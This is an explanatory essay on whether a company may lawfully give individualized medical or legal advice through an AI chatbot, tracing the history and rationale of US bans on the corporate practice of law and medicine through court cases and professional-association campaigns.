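# Can a Corporation Lawfully Exercise Professional Judgment Through an AI Model?

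## What is professional judgment, and who may exercise it?

In much of the United States, a business corporation may not practice medicine or law, even through licensed doctors or lawyers it hires. Lawyers call this the corporate practice ban, and it applies in addition to the rule that a person needs a license to practice. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now offer chatbots, and people ask them about their own medical and legal problems. Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether a company practices a profession when its model advises a particular person, and under what conditions it could lawfully do so.

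Suppose a man breaks his leg in a car crash and develops a blood clot. His doctor puts him on a blood thinner, and after six weeks his gums begin to bleed. Meanwhile, the other driver's insurer offers him $18,000 to sign a release. He asks a chatbot whether he can stop the medicine and whether he should sign.

The chatbot could give general information, such as that blood thinners make bleeding more likely and stopping one early can let a new clot form, or that a release usually ends the right to ask for more money, even if the injury turns out worse than it looked. This information applies to anyone and could be printed in a leaflet. The chatbot could instead ask for his dose, his other drugs and his latest blood test, and then tell him to keep taking the tablets. It could ask about his wages and hospital bills and tell him to refuse the offer. These answers are professional judgment because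 they apply specialist knowledge to one person's circumstances in order to advise or decide for that person.

Questions like his are common. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the health policy research organization KFF, found that 32% of US adults had turned to AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Most of them wanted quick advice, and some, especially younger adults, had trouble affording or getting care. The Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) found that people used chatbots to help diagnose themselves and to understand what a doctor had told them. Nearly all found the information helpful, though that is poor evidence that the diagnoses were correct. In law, the demand comes from people who have no lawyer. *Rethinking Unauthorized Practice of Law in the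 Age of AI*, from the Cyberjustice Laboratory, a research group in Montreal, cites figures showing that about 66% of the US population had at least one legal problem over four years, and that fewer than half of those problems were resolved.

Court clerks hear versions of the settlement question every day, and Illinois has given them a desk card for it. The Illinois Courts' *What information Can I Provide to Court Users?* (2025) treats neutral, factual statements about the law and its procedures as legal information, and guidance on someone's rights based on that person's own facts as legal advice. Clerks may tell people what they could do, but not what they should do. If someone asks how to serve papers on an opponent, the clerk describes the three approved methods and lets them choose. By that test, a clerk could explain to the injured man what a release does, but could not tell him to sign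 it or predict how his case would end. The National Center for State Courts' guide *Legal advice vs. legal information* describes advice as strategy.

The card's rules are cautious (a clerk may check a form for completeness but not for accuracy), and they govern court staff, not software companies. The boundary is less clear for everyone else. According to Nevada Lawyer (2012), courts decide what counts as the practice of law on the facts of each case, and the rule of thumb is whether the work involves professional judgment about another person's individual needs.

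These rules reserve to professionals the use of specialist knowledge to judge a particular person's problem, not the knowledge itself. *EC 3-5*, a passage from an older ethics code for lawyers published by the University of Houston Law Center, treats a single definition of legal practice as neither necessary nor desirable. It relies instead on the lawyer's "educated ability to relate the general body and philosophy of law" to a client's specific problem. Police officers and court clerks, by contrast, need special knowledge of the law for their jobs but do not exercise that judgment. The Medical Board of California's *Information Pertaining to the Practice of Medicine* similarly reserves to licensed physicians decisions about diagnostic tests, referrals and the patient's overall care, including treatment options, which covers whether this man should stop his blood thinner.

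### What a license certifies

A license is the state's permission for a qualified individual to practice a profession. *A Guide to the Essentials of a Modern Medical Practice Act*, a model for state legislatures, describes medical practice as "a privilege granted by the people" rather than a natural right.

Candidates earn the privilege through education, supervised experience and examinations. California issued 6,640 physician's licenses in the year to June 2025, most of them based on a national licensing examination, according to the Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). New physicians there must also complete 36 months of postgraduate training. For lawyers the main hurdle is the bar examination, which 11,971 applicants took in California in 2025, according to the State Bar of California's *At a Glance*. New lawyers must also pass a moral character check and swear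 an oath to carry out an attorney's duties faithfully. Doctors usually recite an oath at medical school by custom, but their license does not generally depend on it.

A medical license certifies less than many patients suppose. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) explains that US medical licenses are not specific to a specialty, so a psychiatrist and a surgeon hold the same license, and that the law does not absolutely require specialty certification. The injured man's dermatologist could lawfully advise him about his blood thinner. Once physicians are licensed, California requires them to complete 50 hours of continuing education every two years.

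After a doctor is licensed, a state medical board can investigate a complaint, hold a hearing, and then fine the doctor, order more training, restrict prescribing, or suspend or revoke the license. The FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* lists neglect of a patient, fraud, and care below the accepted standard among the grounds for discipline. Discipline is separate from a malpractice suit, in which a patient sues for money. An insurer may settle a malpractice claim without anyone deciding who was at fault, so a settlement proves little about the doctor.

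California rarely removes physicians or lawyers from practice. In the year to June 2025, the Medical Board of California received 9,707 complaints, revoked 38 physicians' licenses and accepted the surrender of 88 more, out of about 155,000 in force. That is roughly one physician in 1,200. Over the same twelve months, the State Bar of California opened 21,205 cases and obtained discipline against 154 lawyers, 69 of whom lost the right to practice, according to its *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). That is about one in 4,000 of the state's 278,430 licensed lawyers. These figures do not show whether few professionals deserve removal or regulators catch few of those who do. The process is also slow, with cases that reached the State Bar's own court taking 757 days on average.

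The license also brings a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to put a client's or patient's interests ahead of one's own. In one State Bar of California case, a lawyer breached this duty while managing a trust for an elderly client. He had the trust pay a construction company about $150,000 to repair the client's house. He had set up and controlled the company, which employed his son, and he sought no competing bids. The state's supreme court ordered his disbarment in July 2025, nine years after the first charges. A company that sells software ordinarily owes its customers no such duty. It must not deceive them and must keep its contract, but it may run its business for the benefit of its shareholders.

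### Who may practice, who may employ, who may own

Unauthorized practice, usually called unlicensed practice in medicine, means doing what only license holders may do, or claiming to be one, without the license. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 2052*, published by Public.Law, a person who diagnoses, treats or prescribes for any physical or mental condition without a license faces a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment or both, as does anyone who helps. If the injured man's friend, who has never passed a bar examination, charges him $200 to assess his claim and then signs a demand letter to the insurer, the friend has practiced law without authorization. The same is true of a suspended lawyer who does this.

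Holding out means presenting oneself to the public as licensed or entitled to practice, and doing so without a license is a breach in itself. An unlicensed person who advertises as a physician breaks the California statute before treating anyone, regardless of the quality of their advice.

The corporate practice ban prohibits a business corporation from practicing a profession, either directly or by employing licensed professionals. New York's version for law is section 495 of its Judiciary Law (New York State Senate, *Corporations and voluntary associations not to practice law*, 2014). Under section 495, no corporation may furnish lawyers, render legal services or hold itself out as entitled to give legal advice. The company risks a fine of up to $5,000, and each officer or employee who takes part commits a misdemeanor. It is no defense that the employee is an admitted lawyer. Exceptions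 include professional corporations (companies that license holders own and control), prepaid legal services, and organizations whose main purpose is legal help for the poor. A company may also employ lawyers for its own affairs, which is why banks and manufacturers can have legal departments.

California's ban on the corporate practice of medicine rests on a single clause, under which corporations have "no professional rights, privileges, or powers." The Medical Board of California says the ban is meant to keep unlicensed people from interfering with a physician's judgment. The board's example of a breach is a spa that offers Botox injections and laser hair removal and hires a physician as its "medical director." Even if the physician is competent, the spa breaches the ban because the physician does not own the practice.

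Limits on ownership and fee sharing bind the professional. For lawyers, the main one is Rule 5.4 of the model ethics rules that the American Bar Association publishes for states to adopt. Most US jurisdictions follow its ban on fee sharing and nonlawyer ownership, according to APRL (2024), an association of lawyers who work on professional ethics. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.4* (2015) is typical. A lawyer may not share legal fees with a nonlawyer, form a partnership with one if any of its activities are the practice of law, or let whoever pays the bill direct the lawyer's judgment. A lawyer who gives an advertising agency a tenth of every fee from the clients it sends breaks the rule. The rule allows a bonus or retirement plan for the firm's secretaries, even if it draws on profits. According to Abella (2026), in *Navigating California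 Rule 5.4*, the restrictions protect the lawyer's duty to act solely in the client's interest.

Medicine has similar rules. New York generally requires every shareholder of a medical professional corporation to be a physician, and some states also forbid doctors from splitting fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Corporate Practice of Medicine Doctrine*.

These rules are easy to confuse because a single arrangement can break more than one. If an investor-owned company hires an admitted lawyer to advise the public, the advice comes from someone licensed to give it. But the company still breaks a corporate practice ban like New York's, and the lawyer breaks a rule like the one in Massachusetts against practicing in a business with nonlawyer owners.

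### The position of a company that offers a model

An AI company, meaning a firm that builds a model or offers it to the public, is in a different position from that employer. If its chatbot tells the injured man to stay on the drug and refuse the $18,000, no license holder has formed either judgment, which raises the question of unauthorized practice. The corporate practice ban is also at issue because a corporation is offering the service. The Cyberjustice Laboratory observes that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot practice law, so the model cannot be the offender, but the corporations that design and deploy such systems are legal persons whom the state can regulate. The developer that builds the model and the deployer that puts it into a product, such as an app for accident claims, may be separate corporations.

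Solving one problem can leave the other in place. If the company paid a physician to review and approve each answer about medication, the advice would reflect a licensed person's judgment, but in a state like California a business owned by nonphysicians would still be offering patient care. If a group of lawyers instead owned the claims app through a professional corporation, the ownership would be proper, but still no lawyer would be exercising judgment on the individual answers. Rule 5.4 governs lawyers, so it applies once a lawyer joins the venture but does not directly regulate a software company that employs none.

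New York's section 495 links the two bans by prohibiting corporations from rendering services that a person not admitted to practice could not lawfully render. A company may therefore publish general information about releases, as any unlicensed person may, but whether it may tailor an answer to someone's situation is disputed. Some lawyers would exempt AI systems from the unauthorized practice rules altogether. The Cyberjustice Laboratory points out that those rules assume a human delivers the service. One proposal would apply them only to people who pose as lawyers or represent others, and leave harmful software to consumer protection law. A company could then offer advice freely as long as its model was not presented as having legal authority.

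States write most of these rules through their legislatures, courts and licensing boards, and the rules differ widely. Alaska takes a narrow view of unauthorized legal practice, while Georgia and Texas take a broad one. Illinois lets hospitals employ physicians. Under the D.C. Bar's version of Rule 5.4, nonlawyers may take part in a law firm on written conditions.

Whether the service is free can matter. The West Virginia State Bar's *Definition of the Practice of Law* (2020) says that a person who advises another on how legal principles apply to the facts is practicing law "with or without compensation." The corresponding example in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-1001. General definition* covers advice given for direct or indirect compensation where a relationship of trust or reliance exists, though Nebraska's list of examples is not exhaustive. A free chatbot that told the man to refuse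 the insurer's offer would clearly fit West Virginia's wording. In Nebraska, the company could argue that nobody had paid for the advice, and the other side could reply that the company was compensated indirectly because free users help sell subscriptions.

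## Why were corporations barred from practicing law?

The prohibition in New York's section 495 dates from 1909. In 1910, the state's highest court explained the reasons for it in a case about a company that sold legal help by subscription, and courts in other states repeated those reasons for decades.

The Co-operative Law Company incorporated in 1901 with $500 in capital, later raised to $25,000. Lawyers on its payroll drew up contracts and wills, managed estates and fought lawsuits for its subscribers. The directors chose the lawyers and set the general schedule of fees. The legislature then made it a misdemeanor, from September 1909, for a corporation to practice law or supply lawyers to others. In June, before the law took effect, the company asked a state appeals court to approve its existence under the new statute. Nobody appeared to object, and the court agreed. In November the chairman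 of the Brooklyn Bar Association's grievance committee asked the same court to withdraw its approval. The court did, and the company appealed.

In *Matter of Co-Operative Law Co* (1910), the New York Court of Appeals had to decide what the law had been before 1909, because that year's statute exempted corporations lawfully engaged in a business that an existing statute authorized. The company relied on a general law that let three or more people form a corporation for "any lawful business." The court held that this meant a business open to anyone who cared to enter it. Only individuals who had earned a license could practice law. The company had therefore been unlawful from the start, and the 1909 statute only reinforced existing state policy.

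### The court's reasons

Judge Vann, writing for a unanimous court, first reasoned that a corporation can never earn a law license because it cannot study, pass an examination or swear an oath. This reason would apply however a corporation delivered its service, even if it employed no lawyers.

The court then held that a corporation may not do through hired lawyers what it may not do itself, since that would be an evasion. This step does depend on employment, and it is the weakest in the opinion because it assumes that when a company's licensed lawyer gives advice, the company is the one practicing law. Critics have answered that a trucking company needs no driver's license to run trucks. *Auto Clubs and the Lost Origins of the Access-to-Justice Crisis*, Engstrom and Stone's history of the bar's fight with its corporate rivals, quotes this comparison with approval.

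The court's main worry was loyalty. A lawyer on a company's payroll would take directions from the company, and the client would have no contract with him. If the man with the broken leg had been a subscriber, a company paying its lawyer a flat salary would have gained little from months of work on his claim. It might have wanted the lawyer to settle for the $18,000 and move on to the next file, and the lawyer would have had a reason to comply because the company paid his wages. In this form, the argument depends on a human employee who serves both the company and the client. If no lawyer stands between the company and the customer, there is no divided loyalty, although the company may still prefer the quick settlement.

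The court also objected that nobody could disbar a corporation. This was overstated for the Co-operative Law Company, since a court could still disbar its lawyers, but the company could have replaced a disbarred lawyer and carried on. The objection is stronger against a company with no lawyers, because a court would have no one to disbar.

The court's last objection was to the profit motive. It feared a business with "no guide except the sordid purpose to earn money for stockholders." This objection is about who owns the company, so it applies whether or not lawyers work there. Law partners also want to make money, but each of them has a license to lose. Vann added that taking orders from a money-making corporation would degrade the bar, which is a concern for lawyers' standing at least as much as for clients.

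The court warned that the company's shareholders might include no lawyers and that its members might lack character or learning, but it did not mention any subscriber whom the company had served badly. It also reasoned that a corporation could not practice law by hiring lawyers, just as it could not practice medicine by hiring doctors. LSU Law Center's *Corporate Practice of Medicine* traces the bans on corporate medical practice to the ban on corporate law practice.

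### Who was exempt

Besides the exception for a company's own legal affairs, the 1909 statute exempted title insurers, which check that a seller owns a property and cover the buyer if not. The court saw no conflict in this exemption, since anyone could search a title and the insurers defended only their own interests. Charities that helped poor people could operate with a court's approval.

The exemption for charities fits poorly with the loyalty argument, because a charity's lawyer also answers to an employer who is not the client. Unlike a business corporation, a charity has no shareholders, which suggests that the legislature worried more about profit than about who employed the lawyer.

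Section 495 has since gained both exemptions and prohibitions. The version published by the New York State Senate also exempts nonprofits that provide legal services incidentally to another main purpose. Its exemption for prepaid legal services, on its wording alone, covers something close to what the Co-operative Law Company sold. The section also bars corporations from taking payment for preparing deeds, wills or court pleadings. A corporation may supply a lawyer with information or clerical help, provided that the lawyer remains fully responsible to the client.

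### The trust companies

The bar's first large quarrel was with trust companies, which manage estates and trusts for a fee. They wanted people to name them as executors and trustees, and some advertised free wills to attract customers. *The Establishment of Cordial Relations Between the Bar and the Corporate Fiduciaries* gives the lawyers' side of the quarrel. Its author, John G. Jackson, had chaired the American Bar Association's committee on unauthorized practice from 1931 to 1934. In the first case to reach an appeals court, in 1917, a customer walked into the People's Trust Company with one of its advertisements. A trust officer telephoned a lawyer from the firm the company regularly used. The lawyer took instructions, drafted the will and supervised the signing the next day. He charged nothing, and the will named the trust company as executor. The New York court held that the company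 had committed the crime of practicing law.

Trust companies that drew wills had a clear conflict of interest. A trust company earns fees for as long as a trust lasts, so it does best from long trusts that give it wide powers and little liability. It earns no trustee's fees if the customer leaves the money directly to the children. In *Functions of the Trust Company in the Field of Law*, a talk to fellow New York lawyers, Robert H. Jackson, who later sat on the US Supreme Court, described a Chicago bank that drew 150 to 200 wills a year. The bank charged nothing if the customer named it as executor and $5 to $25 otherwise.

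At least one customer was harmed. In *Jothann v. Irving Trust Company* (1934), as John G. Jackson tells it, a woman with little business experience owned about $200,000 of stock in a Detroit bank. She agreed with a trust officer that the company would sell the stock and spread the money across safer investments. The document she signed instead let the company keep all the stock and limited its liability for losses. She never met the lawyers who drafted it. The court ordered the agreement rewritten to match what she had been promised. Those lawyers belonged to an outside firm, as did the one in the 1917 case, so a rule against employing lawyers would not have covered either case. The problem was that the company chose the lawyer and passed on the instructions. The court was able to repair the damage under ordinary trust law, without any ban on corporate practice.

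The American Security & Trust Company in Washington won its case. It had twenty officers and employees who were members of the bar, but it drew no wills and told customers with legal problems to see their own lawyers, though it explained taxes and trusts to them free of charge. In *Merrick v. American Security & Trust Co* (1939), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these explanations were incidental to the company's lawful business and were not the practice of law. The court accepted the loyalty argument in principle, saying that an employer between lawyer and client "tends to dilute the lawyer's loyalty." But it also found that salaried and outside lawyers had similar motives and were under the same public control, which undercuts part of the 1910 opinion. And it admitted that judges, as former practitioners, tend to keep "the loyalties and prejudices of their old guild."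 The dissenting judge thought that in most cases a trust company's lawyer who advised a customer was serving two clients whose interests partly conflicted.

By then, bar and banking associations had mostly settled their dispute. They had signed more than 33 joint declarations, and the bankers' national code accepted that trust companies should not practice law.

### Protecting clients or protecting incomes

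Meanwhile, the bar had begun to oppose organizations with much less to gain from bad advice. In the 1920s many local auto clubs gave members free legal help, funded by annual dues. The roughly 1,100 clubs affiliated with the American Automobile Association handled 30,069 civil claims in 1929, according to Engstrom and Stone. In 1928 the American Bar Association adopted Canon 35, an ethics rule against letting any "lay agency" control or exploit a lawyer's services, and state and city bar associations began to sue.

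The Chicago Bar Association took the 65,000-member Chicago Motor Club to court in 1931. It also removed an exception for such clubs that it had added to its own ethics code only three years earlier. The club submitted extensive evidence about its work, while the bar submitted none. The court's commissioner found that the club's lawyers ran their cases as they saw fit and that the service was valuable to members. He still concluded that the club was practicing law, and in 1935 the Illinois Supreme Court agreed, holding that the club's nonprofit status made no difference. In 1931 the club's lawyers had handled 8,640 property damage claims that few private lawyers would have wanted, since they were worth an average of $12.39 each.

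Bar leaders were often open about their financial motives. Richard Merrick, who brought the Washington case and several others, asked what chance a young lawyer had against banks, real estate agents and accountants. An Illinois bar leader said in 1937 that the campaign existed to protect the public and to improve "the situation of the lawyers." The strongest evidence of a financial motive is probably a 1932 agreement in California, under which the big auto clubs gave up injury claims and kept only property claims small enough for small claims court. Clients with small claims need loyal lawyers as much as clients with large ones do, so the agreement makes better sense as a division of the market than as a way to protect clients.

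John G. Jackson called the charge of self-interest "completely wrong," because bad legal work by laymen creates more work for lawyers. Robert H. Jackson agreed that lawsuits over the mistakes of bankers and notaries had brought lawyers business. But he doubted that lawyers could do all the work they claimed for themselves, and he thought banks disciplined their employees better than the bar disciplined lawyers. A bank could quietly dismiss a young employee on suspicion, but a court could disbar a lawyer only on legal evidence, which another lawyer had to gather for no reward. If Robert Jackson was right, the 1910 court relied too much on disbarment.

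Engstrom and Stone conclude that self-interest was key to the campaign, though not its only cause. Their case is strong for the auto clubs. They concede they cannot show that every member was well served, but the bar had every reason to produce a mistreated member and, as far as they could find, never did. Their conclusion fits the trust companies less well, because a company that depends on trustee's fees has a reason to recommend a trust. The Depression cannot explain New York's rule, because the statute came twenty years earlier, but lawyers there were already worried about income. In 1909 the New York County Lawyers' Association complained that a few corporations had "annihilated the business of many hundred lawyers."

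The campaign also shifted control of the rules from legislatures to courts. Legislatures had kept writing exceptions for popular services such as auto clubs, so the bar argued in court that only judges could regulate lawyers. The Massachusetts high court went furthest in 1935, when it held that the legislature could forbid corporations to practice law but could not allow it. This is why it was the supreme courts of Utah and Arizona that recently loosened ownership rules in those states.

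### The unions and the NAACP

In *NAACP v. Button* (1963), the US Supreme Court protected the civil rights organization's lawsuits from a Virginia statute against outside groups that backed other people's cases. Princeton University's *NAACP v. Button*, a casebook chapter, describes the statute as part of the state's "massive resistance" to school desegregation. A year later the Court ruled for the Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen, a union that directed injured members to lawyers it had chosen. In both cases the Court relied on the First Amendment, which protects people's freedom to join together to assert their legal rights.

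The 1967 case came closest to the facts of 1910. The United Mine Workers in Illinois paid a lawyer a salary to bring injured miners' compensation claims. Over six years, the union's legal department processed almost 2,000 claims and collected more than $2 million, all of which went to the miners or their families. The Illinois Supreme Court ordered the union to stop, quoting its own Chicago Motor Club ruling. The bar association could not identify any client the arrangement had harmed. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a "remote possibility of harm" from theoretically conflicting interests could not justify such a heavy burden on the members' rights. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United Transportation Union v. State Bar of Michigan* explains that in 1971 the Court sided with another union, which sent members to particular lawyers and capped their fees at 25% of any recovery.

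These rulings badly weaken the claim that a lawyer on someone else's payroll will betray the client. The miners' lawyer had the kind of employer that the 1910 court feared, yet after some 2,000 claims nobody could show that a conflict had actually arisen. The rulings do much less to answer concerns about profit, because the union took no share of the awards and existed to serve the people its lawyer represented. The Court was also protecting the members' right to act together, which a company that sells advice to strangers cannot easily claim.

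The American Bar Association relaxed its rules slowly. At first they allowed group legal services only as far as the Constitution required, but Rule 5.4's ban on practicing in a business with nonlawyer owners now covers only for-profit companies. Engstrom and Stone think most of the old auto clubs, as nonprofits, could probably reopen their legal departments today, but they found none that had.

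## Why were corporations barred from practicing medicine?

When New York's highest court ruled against the Co-operative Law Company in 1910, it assumed that a corporation could not practice medicine by hiring doctors. That rule was then far from settled. Railroads, mines and lumber companies had employed doctors for about half a century, and in 1905 two state supreme courts had sided with businesses whose owners held no license. The ban developed over the next three decades, mostly in response to two kinds of business.

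### Company doctors and medical companies

The older of the two was the employer with a doctor on its payroll. *Ethical and Legal Restrictions on Contract and Corporate Practice of Medicine* (Lauer, 1939) traces this arrangement to remote work sites of the mid-nineteenth century. Doctors called it contract practice, a term that came to cover any deal in which a third party contracts with a doctor to treat a group of people.

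Miners usually paid for the service themselves. According to e-WV, West Virginia's online encyclopedia, coal companies deducted a fixed sum from each miner's wages. In 1923 federal investigators found that single miners paid $0.75 to $1.25 a month and married miners $1.50 to $2, and that the fee covered all medical care except surgery and childbirth. Some companies passed the whole sum to the doctor, while others kept 10% to 20% for collecting it.

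The system brought doctors to places too small to support one. But the company chose the doctor, and its interests could conflict with an injured patient's. Suppose the man with the broken leg had been a miner who broke it underground. The company doctor would have set the leg, but his opinion could also have helped decide whether the injury came from work and when the man was fit to go back. The company would have saved money if the doctor found that the injury didn't come from work or that the man could go back sooner.

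Workers' compensation laws, which spread in the early twentieth century, made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. *Company Doctors and Working Class Unrest* (2020), published by LAWCHA, an association of labor historians, summarizes the historian Nate Holdren's account of how employers then tried to avoid hiring people the new rules had made too risky, with company doctors doing much of the screening. Licensing exams could not prevent the resulting harm, because a doctor could correctly diagnose an applicant's weak heart and the company could still use the diagnosis to turn the applicant away.

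The other kind of business sold medical care to the public. *Be Not Afraid of Change* (Huberfeld, 2004) describes entrepreneurs with no medical training who hired doctors, advertised their services and kept the profit. Several who ended up in court were selling quack remedies. Lauer's examples include cancer institutes with secret fluids and powders, cures for the "liquor habit," and clinics that existed to sell the owner's medicines. A clinic that charged for each cure profited from prescribing more, whereas a mining company that kept part of a fixed monthly deduction had little to gain from extra treatment.

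### What Navy doctors found in the coal towns

A strike led the federal government to conduct its first medical survey of the soft-coal towns. In 1946 soft-coal miners walked out for safer conditions and a health and welfare fund, and President Truman seized the mines when negotiations failed, according to DocsTeach's *A Medical Survey of the Bituminous Coal Industry*. The settlement included a federal survey of medical care, sanitation and housing in coal-mining areas. Rear Admiral Joel Boone led the survey, according to Navy Medicine. Time reported that five teams of Navy doctors and helpers visited towns from Virginia to Montana and judged most mining towns "a menace to healthful living."

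The Coal Mines Administration's *A Medical Survey of the Bituminous Coal Industry* (1947) covered whole towns, including their housing and sanitation as well as their doctors, so its findings cannot show whether a company doctor's loyalties hurt his patients.

Miners had complained about company doctors for years. *Part of the yellow dog*, a study of their campaign against the system, describes an earlier inquiry in 157 Appalachian communities that supported their complaints. But poor care in remote camps could also have come from low pay or a shortage of doctors, so the inquiry is stronger evidence that company medicine was bad than that the employer's interests were the cause. In 1946 the miners' union curtailed the system by setting up a Welfare and Retirement Fund.

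More recent evidence on loyalty comes from the same industry. *Doctors hired by employers to examine miner X-rays for black lung*, in Safety+Health, reports that University of Illinois Chicago researchers compared nearly 64,000 readings of miners' chest X-rays by 264 doctors, all from claims for black lung benefits filed between 2000 and 2013. WOUB, a public broadcaster in Ohio, reports that doctors working for miners found no black lung in just over 51% of readings. All the doctors held a federal certificate for reading such X-rays, yet the more often mine operators hired a doctor, the less likely that doctor was to find the disease. The study cannot show whether the money changed doctors' minds or whether each side hired doctors who already tended to favor it.

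### How courts and the medical association built the rule

Early court decisions did not all favor a ban. The dissent in the California Supreme Court's *Painless Parker v. Board of Dental Exam* (1932) quotes the two rulings of 1905. The Nebraska court found it "impossible to conceive of an impersonal entity" judging the symptoms of a disease. It reasoned that only the company's doctors could do that, so the company was not practicing medicine when it signed contracts and collected fees. Five years later, Judge Vann started from the same premise, that a corporation cannot have professional skill, but concluded that it could not hire people who had it. The Nebraska court's argument depends on a human making the diagnosis, and a company that offers a medical chatbot does not meet that condition.

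In the Washington case, the court struck down a law that made it a crime to own or run a dental office without a license, because it saw no danger to the public as long as those who worked on patients' teeth were licensed. The court noted that under the law, a dentist's widow who kept the office open with licensed staff would have been a criminal. A Missouri court remarked in 1907 that hospital corporations regularly hired doctors and nobody had ever accused them of practicing medicine.

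The companies that lost tended to be unsympathetic defendants. Lauer cites a 1915 New York ruling against treatment tied to the sale of medicines and a 1917 ruling against a cure for drinkers. Courts had no reason to draw fine distinctions in such cases, so they adopted a broad rule that corporations could not practice medicine at all.

Meanwhile, the American Medical Association (AMA), the doctors' national organization, was writing its own rules. Huberfeld dates its opposition to corporate medicine to its founding in 1847, but Lauer points out that its ethics code had no specific clause on contract practice before 1912. The 1912 clause made it unprofessional for doctors to work under conditions that prevented adequate service to patients or interfered with "reasonable competition among the physicians of a community." In 1922 the AMA's Judicial Council argued that if public policy barred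 corporations from practicing law, there was even more reason to bar them from practicing medicine, because doctors have a more intimate relationship with patients than lawyers have with clients. The council argued from principle and cited no evidence about patients.

Two amendments followed in 1934. One barred doctors from working on terms that gave a lay employer "a direct profit" from their fees. The other accepted contract practice in general but listed conditions that made a contract unethical. Some of these bans protected patients, such as those on denying them a free choice of doctor or making adequate care impossible. Others, such as those on underbidding and interference with competition, mainly protected doctors from one another. The association could expel members who broke these rules, and Lauer notes that an expelled doctor might lose access to good hospitals, which could mean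 financial ruin.

### Painless Parker

The leading case on whether a company could run just the business side of a practice involved Painless Parker, a dentist who had legally changed his first name from Edgar. By the late 1920s he had fourteen offices in California, nominally run by a corporation called Painless Parker Dentist. It leased them from the Associated Dental Supply Company, which had no dentist on its board. The supply company received the offices' takings and paid the rent and the dentists' salaries. Any surplus belonged to it or to a third Parker company. Parker drew $20,000 a year. In 1929 the state dental board suspended his license for five years, chiefly for helping an unlicensed person, his own corporation, to practice dentistry.

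Parker argued that his companies handled only the business side of dentistry, which the state had no reason to restrict because it takes no dental skill. The state's attorney general had told the dental board much the same in 1918. The California Supreme Court rejected the distinction because each side of the practice "may extend into the domain of the other." Hiring, for example, looks like a business decision, but an unlicensed owner might choose dentists more for their commercial value than for their skill.

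The court took its loyalty argument from an earlier ruling against a company that sold legal services, but its argument about accountability was more its own. It reasoned that a lay owner could break every professional standard and the dental board could not discipline him, while the dentist could say he was only an employee. The worry was reasonable, though the board had just shown that it could suspend a dentist who worked for a corporation. The ban could even weaken accountability. In another California case, which both sides in *Parker* knew, a department store escaped liability for negligence in its foot-care department on the ground that a corporation could not practice chiropody.

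The fear of lay control also doesn't fit the facts well. The majority found that Parker "unquestionably dominated" his companies, but also called them "the masters of the situation," free to hire dentists against his wishes. It named no patient whom the system had harmed, and faulted Parker for not showing that his methods served the public better than the traditional ones. Justice Langdon dissented by adopting the lower court's opinion, which made fun of one of the charges. The dental board had accused Parker of letting an unlicensed woman share in dental profits, based on her purchase of $151 of investment certificates from the supply company. By that logic, the lower court thought, anyone with shares in a bank that lent money to an unlicensed dentist's landlord would be helping the dentist practice.

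Parker lost, and the rule spread to companies where laypeople had more control. In a similar case in 1931, the Iowa Supreme Court had described a dental company with no dentist among its officers, where unlicensed officials "necessarily determine all its policies." By 1936, when the California Court of Appeal decided *Masters v. Board of Dental Examiners*, California courts called the ban on corporate practice "well settled." The California Attorney General still defends it in court.

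### Whom the rule spared

In 1939 Lauer reviewed the reported decisions and found that most concerned dentists and optometrists, and that many of the optometrists worked in department stores. Cases about medicine proper were rare and usually involved quack cures. He found no ruling that directly stopped a railroad, a factory or a charity from employing doctors. The sociologist Paul Starr later observed the same in *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982), adding that for-profit hospitals had escaped the rule too. So the ban hardly affected the mines, where the evidence that employers' interests hurt patients is strongest.

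Lauer tried to explain the pattern by sorting corporations according to their interests. The interests of a charity or cooperative are roughly those of its patients, and the interests of a clinic owned by doctors are those of its doctors. A commercial company owned by laymen needs profits, which strains the doctor's loyalty even if nobody ever gives him an order. Lauer considered employers harmless, at least those that set aside a fixed budget for their workers' care, but this was too generous, since an employer can save money on compensation without profiting from medicine.

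Doctors also had their own incomes to protect. Gustavson and Taylor's *At Death's Door* cites an 1850 Massachusetts report that put the average doctor's income at $600 a year, about what a better-paid working-class family earned. The 1846 resolution that led to the AMA called for a national body to protect physicians' "interests" as well as to advance their knowledge. Under pressure from the association, medical schools raised their standards and many weak ones closed, and the number of doctors fell from 173 per 100,000 people in 1900 to 125 in 1930, which reduced competition. The reforms also removed schools that sold diplomas, of which there were at least 21 in 1894, so the public's interest cannot be separated from the profession's in this history.

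Nonprofit plans provide a cleaner test because they had no shareholders. In 1937 federal employees in Washington, D.C., formed the Group Health Association, a cooperative owned by its patients that paid salaried doctors out of monthly dues. A federal court upheld the plan in 1938, the only ruling on such a cooperative that Lauer could find. The AMA and its local society fought the plan by taking action against its doctors and pressing hospitals to turn them away. In December 1938 a federal grand jury indicted both organizations under antitrust law. A jury convicted them in 1941, and the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1943. Elsewhere, bans on corporate practice and later laws requiring doctors to control prepaid plans kept similar cooperatives from opening.

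Protecting patients does not easily explain this episode. The AMA could not object that outside investors were exploiting Group Health's doctors, and the members could vote out managers who let them down. That leaves the threat Group Health posed to doctors who charged by the visit. The AMA may well have had better motives for shutting down cancer cures that used secret powders, so protecting doctors' income best explains the ethics code's rules on competition and the campaign against cooperatives.

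### How the bans gave way to prepaid care

One large prepaid plan grew out of company medicine. In the 1930s and 1940s, the surgeon Sidney Garfield ran prepaid care for workers on the industrialist Henry Kaiser's construction projects and in his shipyards. The plan opened to the public in 1945 and became Kaiser Permanente. To avoid the corporate practice problem, a nonprofit health plan enrolls members and collects their dues, then contracts with a separate, doctor-run medical group to treat them. The doctors hire, supervise and dismiss their colleagues, so on paper no lay corporation employs the group's physicians. This separation protects clinical decisions from direct orders, but the group still faces the pressure of a shared budget because nearly all its income comes from the plan.

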